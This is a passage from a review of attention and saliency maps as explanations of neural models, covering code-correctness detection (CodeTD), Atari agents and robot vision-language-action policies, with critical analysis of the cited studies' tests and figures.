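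Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues similarly report that a model's poor outputs usually come with too little attention to the kinds of token that matter for the task. They also found that models did badly on long functions. Because attention weights add up to 1, a longer function leaves less weight for each token, so length could cause both the poor output and the low attention.

### How CodeTD measures the link to the prompt

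In *CodeTD*, Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) put attention to a more ambitious use, predicting whether a program is correct before anyone runs it. They start from the idea that a model makes mistakes when its attention shifts away from the prompt. They use "hallucination" more broadly than usual, to mean any program that fails its tests.

CodeTD treats each head's attention map as a graph in which every token is a node. The distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention weight between them, so strongly connected tokens are close. The method first joins all the prompt tokens into one group. It then adds the remaining connections, starting with the shortest, and records the distance at which each generated token or group of tokens merges with another. The main score is the sum of these distances divided by the number of generated tokens.

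Suppose the model has generated "if", "light" and "red", and the strongest connections in two different heads are as follows:

| Token | Head A: strongest link | Distance | Head B: strongest link | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| if | prompt, weight 0.8 | 0.2 | prompt, weight 0.1 | 0.9 |
| light | "if", weight 0.6 | 0.4 | "if", weight 0.6 | 0.4 |
| red | prompt, weight 0.3 | 0.7 | "light", weight 0.7 | 0.3 |
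| Average | | 0.43 | | 0.53 |

In head B, the three generated tokens form their own group and join the prompt only at a distance of 0.9. The higher score reflects this weaker link. One passage in the paper says that a low score indicates detachment, but the definition and the appendix imply the reverse. The score also depends on how strongly the generated tokens attend to one another, not just on their link to the prompt.

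The score improves on a count of strong weights because it needs no threshold. A small change in the weights also changes it only slightly.

Voronkova and colleagues compute a similar score for loops in the graph, repeat both scores with the roles of prompt and program exchanged, and add the average attention weight from a token to itself. They train a classifier made of many decision trees on programs with known test results to combine the resulting six numbers for every head in every layer. The classifier can learn for each head whether a high or a low score goes with correct code, so it could succeed even if the original idea about drifting attention were false. In one head that the paper illustrates, correct programs tended to have more and longer-lasting loops than incorrect programs.

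### Detection results

Voronkova and colleagues did not split solutions to the same problem between the training and test data. The scores below are for BigCodeBench, which they regard as the most practically relevant of their benchmarks. As with the agent runs earlier, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pylint is a conventional program that checks Python code for mistakes without running it.

| Model that wrote the code | CodeTD | Best other attention-based detector | Average token probability | Pylint |
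|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.692 | 0.676 | 0.501 | 0.612 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.837 | 0.853 | 0.794 | 0.595 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.750 | 0.731 | 0.571 | 0.601 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.700 | 0.703 | 0.515 | 0.638 |
| Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.547 | 0.605 |

Attention contains information about correctness that the other two methods don't capture. CodeTD's graphs are only slightly better here than other ways of processing the attention weights, but their advantage was larger on the easier HumanEval problems. On those, CodeTD scored 0.864 for DeepSeek-Coder, compared with 0.817 for the best alternative and 0.585 for program length alone.

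Part of such a score could come from recognising difficult problems rather than wrong solutions. A second experiment compared solutions to the same problem, which largely rules this out as the whole explanation. Each model wrote 25 solutions to every HumanEval problem, and CodeTD chose the one it rated most likely to be correct. For DeepSeek-Coder, this solved 56.7 per cent of problems, compared with 39.1 per cent when the solution was chosen at random. For Magicoder, which already solved 72.5 per cent, the gain was under two percentage points, well within the variation between test groups.

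The classifier was less accurate on unfamiliar data. In ten tests where it was trained on HumanEval and tested on another benchmark, MBPP, or the reverse, it scored between 0.569 and 0.803. It beat the alternatives in eight of these tests, and average token probability did better in the other two. On prompts of more than 500 tokens, it scored only 0.561 for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.584 for Qwen2.5-Coder, with wide variation. The models that wrote the code all had at most 34 billion parameters and are older than current systems, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

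### Predicting a fault without explaining it

CodeTD rates a whole program without showing why it might be wrong, and Voronkova and colleagues state that it can't locate a bug. About 78 per cent of the failures were logical errors, where the program ran but gave a wrong result. A developer who learns that such a program is probably wrong still has to find the mistake.

The features also seem to reveal little about how the original model came to make its mistake. In one experiment, one model wrote the code and the attention maps came from another model that read it. Magicoder's maps worked best for most of the models that wrote code, even though Magicoder had not produced the errors. The classifier may therefore be detecting largely a property of the prompt and the program that appears in the attention maps of any capable model.

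They also asked DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, whether programs written by the small DeepSeek-Coder were correct. Its answers were more accurate than the classifier's, and combining the two was more accurate still. R1 worked through the code step by step on test cases. Such reasoning can be wrong or unfaithful, but a developer can check particular steps by running the program.

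In another study, a signal predicted a model's behaviour but gave little control over it. In *That's Deprecated! Understanding, Detecting, and Steering Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) told Llama models that a Python function the models had just used no longer existed, then checked whether they used it again. They ran similar tests with false answers to factual questions. Attention maps sometimes highlighted less relevant words, and did not always reflect whether the models had followed the prompt or their earlier knowledge. The paper does not report how often this mismatch occurred.

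The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal vectors to predict which source of information an answer would follow. Trained on the factual questions and tested on code, it reached 80.65 per cent accuracy in the best layer of the largest model, though most layers stayed near chance. Next, they shifted the model's vectors along the direction the classifier had learned. Most answers should have switched to the other source if that direction controlled the choice, but only 12.6 per cent did.

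Some comparisons are more favourable to attention. Paltenghi and colleagues cite a finding that the tokens left after reducing a program largely overlap with those that receive the most attention. This connects attention weights to an effect on the output, although reduced programs are often unnatural.

Locating a defect would be a harder and more useful test, because researchers know the correct answer. They can insert a mistake on one line, rank all the lines by the attention they receive, and see how high the faulty line ranks. The ranking should at least beat a rule that picks every condition or the longest line. In the driving policy, for example, a sensor that reports "RED" in capitals makes line 4 faulty, but a model might attend to line 4 in any version because it contains a condition.

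The repair test suggested earlier for vulnerable functions would help to separate these possibilities. If changing line 4 to accept capitals lowered the model's estimated probability that the program is wrong, but renaming a variable on that line did not, this would link the estimate to the defect, though not necessarily to the highlighted weights.

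## Attention maps in policies that act

Unlike a code model's judgment of a function, a policy's action changes what the agent observes next, so part of the explanation for an action may lie in earlier steps. Suppose a neural network drives the car and brakes for a red light at a distance of 20 and a speed of 8, as the eight-line policy would. An attention map might highlight the light and the speedometer, but it can't show why the car was travelling at 8. At a speed of 4, the margin would have been 20 − 8 − 5 = 7 and the car would not have braked, so the braking also depended on an earlier choice not to slow down.

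One remedy is to explain several steps at once. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) groups states that the policy is likely to move between, then picks out the states through which it usually leaves each group. On a grid of four connected rooms, the groups roughly match the rooms and the selected states are the doors. Like a written policy summary, this shows where the agent is heading, but not which parts of the image it uses to get there.

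### Attention maps and saliency maps

A saliency map, unlike an attention map, shows how the output responds to the input. Researchers make one by changing a region of the image and running the policy again, or by computing gradients.

Papers often mix up the terms "saliency map" and "attention map". Saulières notes that researchers also call saliency maps attention maps, and counts 15 works that produce saliency maps from attention mechanisms. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "attention" for scores computed by passing the output backwards through the layers, without using attention weights.

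A large attention weight may have no effect on the policy's action. A saliency map made by blurring the input image does measure an effect on the action, but the blurred image may be unlike the training data.

### Maps of game-playing agents

Much of the early work used Atari video games. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how much the policy's output changed. They showed 31 students videos of two agents playing Breakout, in which a paddle keeps a ball in play to knock out bricks. One agent had learned to rely on "hint pixels". After watching the plain videos, 67.7 per cent of the students thought this agent was mainly using the ball. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, the same percentage named the hint pixels.

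Here, the maps helped expose a fault that the researchers already knew about. Every student saw the plain videos first, so a second viewing may also have helped a little.

Later methods perturbed different things or scored the effect differently. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) scored whole objects, such as a ghost in Pacman, and found that people could match the resulting maps to the right game scenes. *Explain Your Move* (2019) produced more focused maps by scoring effects specific to the chosen action. In chess, for instance, removing a piece may change the value of every move even if that piece was not a reason for the move the agent made.

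In 2019, Mott and colleagues built attention units into an agent so that researchers could read an attention map directly from its network. This avoids the need to alter images, but the objections to treating an attention weight as an explanation still apply.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that most studies make maps for a single agent in a few situations and judge them by eye. It also describes a 2021 study in which agents' saliency maps became more like human gaze during training as their play improved. Longer training could have caused both changes, so the study is weak evidence that human-like attention improves an agent's play.

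### Testing a claim by altering the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 46 claims from 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. In all 46, the researchers took the highlighted areas to be the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed what the agent had learned. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence, and none of those three concerned attention-based maps. Some claims could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

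"Exploratory Not Explanatory" recommends stating each claim in three parts: which objects are highlighted, what the agent has learned about them, and what behaviour results. A researcher can then change the state of the game and check whether the map and the behaviour change as the claim predicts. The game draws the new image, so it has none of the blurred patches or grey squares that come from editing an image directly.

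The most informative test used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's figure. This suggested that the agent used the score to track its place in a familiar sequence of moves, which is possible because the game always unfolds the same way.

The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways:

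- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 at similar intervals.
- They fixed it at one value between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

They played 50 games under each condition and recorded the reward and the average saliency of the score over the first 1,000 steps. All four changes reduced the reward, some much more than others, usually because the agent died early. But the saliency of the score over time was nearly the same as in the unaltered game. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant.

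Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but can't establish explanations. Their Amidar result partly supports the maps, which highlighted the score, because changing the score did affect play. But the maps didn't show how the agent used the score or how much a given change would reduce its reward. Some of the lost reward may have come from combinations the agent would not have met in training, such as a score of 3,000 at the start of a game.

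In a second Amidar test, the researchers moved enemies closer to the player or further away, and the enemies' saliency hardly changed. The correlations between distance and saliency for the five enemies lay between −0.063 and 0.039. By eye, enemies had seemed to become more salient as they approached the player. Two of the five had shown correlations near −0.3 in ordinary play, which fits that impression, but the test showed that distance was not the cause.

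The researchers tested three kinds of saliency map on one agent for each of two games. They did not test attention weights, but their method would work equally well for an agent with built-in attention.

### What viewers learn

Showing people more of an agent's behaviour may be more useful than showing them where it looks. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in a user study with agents that played Pacman. Participants watched video clips of either important or randomly chosen moments, with or without saliency maps on top. People who saw important moments understood the agents significantly better. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference in most cases, although some evidence suggested that they helped people identify what information an agent relied on.

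Later work mostly looked for something better to combine with the clips. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) concludes from Huber and colleagues' results that saliency maps are lacking, and replaces them with reward decomposition, which splits the reward an agent expects from each action by source. For a car, it might show that braking loses a little progress but avoids a large penalty for a collision. Both the clips and the decomposition brought significant benefits in two user studies. The decomposition is part of how the agent chooses, whereas researchers compute a saliency map afterwards. However, an agent must be designed in a suitable way to provide the decomposition.

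*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tests another alternative, images of how the game would have to look for the agent to act differently. Its study design would also work for attention maps. Participants named the objects that mattered most to each of three Pacman agents, then chose which agent should play on their behalf to reach a given goal. The researchers knew the right choice from the agents' scores over 50 games, so they could measure participants' understanding instead of their satisfaction.

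### Masking a robot's view

A vision-language-action policy is a neural policy that maps camera images and a written instruction, such as "close the jar", to robot movements. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with these policies. They often attend to the background, and some robots follow much the same path even when the images are completely masked. An attention map can't reveal the second problem, because its weights add up to 1 whether or not the image affects the action.

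Their Interventional Significance Score measures the effect on the action directly. The method draws a random mask on a coarse 7 × 7 grid, blurs the masked parts of the image, runs the policy, and measures how far the new action lies from the original. It repeats this with N masks. The score of region i is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{k,i})\,\lVert \hat a_k - a\rVert^2$$

where a is the original action, âₖ is the action under mask k, and p is the probability that a mask keeps a region. The value mₖ,ᵢ is 1 if mask k keeps region i and 0 if it blurs it, so only masks that blur the region count towards its score.

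Suppose an image has three regions, and blurring the jar changes the squared distance by 4, blurring the gripper by 2 and blurring the wall by 0. Three masks each keep one region, so N = 3, p = 1/3 and the divisor is 2.

| Blurred regions | Change in action | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| jar and wall | 4 | jar, wall |
| gripper and wall | 2 | gripper, wall |
| jar and gripper | 6 | jar, gripper |

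The jar scores (4 + 6)/2 = 5, the gripper 4 and the wall 3. The ranking is correct, but the wall gets a substantial score despite having no effect, because the masks that blur it also blur something important. The scores are therefore useful for comparing regions, but they don't measure a region's own effect.

Zhang and colleagues used 100 masks with p = 0.3. Under their formula, this blurs about 70 per cent of the image each time, although they also call p the masking probability, which would mean 30 per cent. Each region's score depends on how often it is randomly selected. With these settings, that count typically varies by 6 or 7 per cent, which could reorder regions with similar scores.

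The squared distance also assumes there is one best action. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, blurring an irrelevant region might switch its choice from left to right and produce a large score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Computing the score takes 5.18 seconds per decision, compared with 0.079 seconds for computing the action, so the score suits later analysis rather than live monitoring.

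### The Nuisance Mass Ratio and success

Zhang and colleagues summarise a map in one number, the Nuisance Mass Ratio. They divide each image into the robot, the objects and surfaces needed for the task, and nuisance regions such as walls, reflections and irrelevant objects. The ratio is the share of the map's highest-scoring pixels that lie in nuisance regions. If the top 10 per cent of an image is 5,000 pixels and 1,500 of them lie in nuisance regions, the ratio is 0.3.

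π0.5, a vision-language-action policy trained on 18 simulated tasks, succeeded in 59.07 per cent of attempts at those tasks and 24.00 per cent of attempts at 23 new ones. Across all 41 tasks, each tested with five random seeds, the ratio had a correlation of −0.77 with the success rate. The policy thus tended to fail more often on tasks where its actions were more sensitive to the background.

It is less clear whether the ratio predicts success in new settings. The −0.77 correlation pools familiar and new tasks, so part of it may only reflect that familiar tasks have both lower ratios and higher success. The five seeds gave nearly the same success rates on many tasks, so the evidence is closer to 41 independent points than 205. The researchers also tried five cut-offs and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation. Small objects could produce the same pattern, since they are hard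 to handle and leave more of the image as nuisance. A stricter test would use the ratio to rank new tasks before measuring success on them.

### Does the faithfulness test favour masking?

Zhang and colleagues compared their Interventional Significance Score with attention maps and with the lengths of the image vectors. In 1,000 episodes, they altered the nuisance regions by adding texture, warping the image or blurring patches. They checked whether a larger change in the robot's action went with a larger change in the map. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for their score, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention and 0.33 to 0.47 for vector length.

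This test favours the masking method. The patch alteration uses the same kind of random blur as the score, on the same grid and with the same p. Unlike attention weights, the score also consists of differences between actions, so an alteration that changes how the policy acts tends to change the map too.

The attention maps were also at a disadvantage because they came from the last layer of the image encoder, before the network combines the image with the instruction. The same image would therefore give the same map for "close the jar" and "open the drawer". The result shows that attention in the encoder is a poor guide to the robot's actions, but not how well attention from the positions that produce the actions would do.

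In a related test of stability, the researchers added noise to the nuisance regions and measured how much the action changed. The average change was 0.002 for the score and for attention, but 0.011 for vector length. The explanation method can't affect what the robot does, so these numbers should have been the same if all three methods used the same episodes and noise.

A fairer comparison would take the tenth of the image that each method ranks as most important, remove it in a way that none of the methods uses, and measure which removal changes the action most.

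### Blocking attention between image, text and action

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) do read attention from the positions that produce the actions, and also block it. They studied π0.5 and OpenVLA, another vision-language-action policy, on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks. The table shows success rates in per cent over 200 attempts for two groups of tasks. One group, LIBERO-10, contains long tasks, usually with two steps.

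| Blocked connection | π0.5: LIBERO-10 | π0.5: Object | OpenVLA: LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA: Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 99.5 | 58.0 | 74.0 |
| Action to image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 32.5 |
| Action to text | 39.0 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Image to text and back | 0.0 | 71.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Image to text and back, action to text | 71.5 | 46.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

π0.5 needs direct access to the image while it chooses its actions, but on many tasks it can do without direct access to the text. OpenVLA always needs the text. An attention map drawn over the camera image would leave out this dependence entirely.

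The last two rows show that a collapse under blocking may not mean the policy needed the blocked information. On LIBERO-10, π0.5 never succeeded when image and text could not exchange information, but it succeeded 71.5 per cent of the time when the actions were also blocked from using the text. Blocking a second connection should not help if the first block had only removed necessary information. More likely, the first block produced unusual vectors at the text positions, and these disrupted the actions.

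The text also includes marker tokens that carry no instruction. Averaged over the study's four groups of tasks, hiding the whole text from π0.5's actions reduced performance by about 14 percentage points, but hiding only the instruction words reduced it by 1.3. The markers may therefore account for most of the drop, perhaps because they serve as attention sinks. The policy could still use the instruction indirectly, since its image positions can take in information from the text before it chooses an action.

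### Where attention and intervention agree

At a coarse level, attention maps and interventions identify the same image regions as important to π0.5 and OpenVLA. On LIBERO-10, π0.5's action positions gave 63 per cent of their image attention to the robot and the relevant objects, and OpenVLA's gave 59 per cent. When Shi and colleagues painted these regions over with background, success fell sharply. Hiding the target object lowered π0.5's average success by 76 points, and hiding the robot lowered OpenVLA's by 69.

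The result also qualifies the observation that attention falls on the background. Zhang and colleagues found widely scattered attention in π0.5's image encoder, whereas Shi and colleagues found most of it on the robot and the objects when they read it from the action positions. The two studies used different tasks and separately trained versions of π0.5, but the choice of position probably explains much of the difference.

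The agreement weakens in finer detail. OpenVLA's most attended patch lay on the robot or a relevant object 96 per cent of the time, but that figure combines the two, so it doesn't show that hiding the robot would reduce success more (by 69 points) than hiding the object (by 48 points). Hiding the background also reduced average success for every policy tested, so regions outside the attention peaks mattered too. The share of attention on a region is also hard to judge without knowing how much of the image the region fills.

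The maps can also make a policy appear to understand more than it does. During the task "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it", attention moved from the stove to the pot at about the right time. But changing the object named in an instruction often failed to redirect the robot. Shi and colleagues conclude that the policies tend to repeat movements suited to the familiar scene.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, find that π0.5 and a second policy, GR00T N1.7, reacted little when the altered instruction used synonyms or named objects missing from the scene, but strongly when "left" became "right". To locate these effects, they ran the policies on the altered instruction and replaced internal vectors with those from the original run. A gradient-based estimate that takes less compute closely matched the results of this intervention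 in GR00T N1.7, but not in π0.5. A gradient-based map that has proved reliable for one policy therefore needs to be checked again before it is used on another.

### Sensitivity at one step and success over a route

In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) compared three attribution methods on policies that follow written directions through a building. They did not test raw attention weights. For 200 decisions, they marked by hand the parts of the image that should matter and measured how much of each map's highest-scoring area lay inside the marks. They also blurred a growing share of the earlier images that each policy keeps as memory, starting with the oldest, and ran the policy on whole routes.

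| Policy | Top 1% inside marks: masking score (%) | Top 1% inside marks: integrated gradients (%) | Routes completed, clear memory (%) | Routes completed, 90% of memory blurred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 66 | 52 | 55.97 | 35.82 |
| AwareVLN | 60 | 46 | 58.21 | 15.67 |
| DualVLN | 55 | 42 | 48.51 | 21.64 |
| NaVILA | 48 | 47 | 50.00 | 14.18 |

The masking score, a version of the Interventional Significance Score, matched the human marks better at the peaks of the maps. The two methods were about equal over the top half of the image, at 34 to 40 per cent. The comparison measures how plausible the maps are, not how faithful. The third method, token activation maps, was good at locating objects such as stairs but gave diffuse maps for "move forward", which corresponds to no particular object.

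Makowski and colleagues found no apparent link between how sensitive a policy was and how often it succeeded, but four policies are too few to rule one out. This is consistent with the −0.77 for π0.5, which concerns where sensitivity lies across tasks rather than how much each policy has.

Blurring the memory changed CorrectNav's individual decisions considerably, but CorrectNav still completed the most routes of the four policies. AwareVLN's decisions were less sensitive, but its success rate fell by more than 42 points, the largest drop. The sensitivity figures are only roughly comparable because the policies plan different numbers of steps ahead. Occasional changed decisions add up over a route, as do disagreements between a network and a program that imitates it. Whether the robot still arrives depends on how well it recovers from them, and an attention map of a single step can't show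 that.
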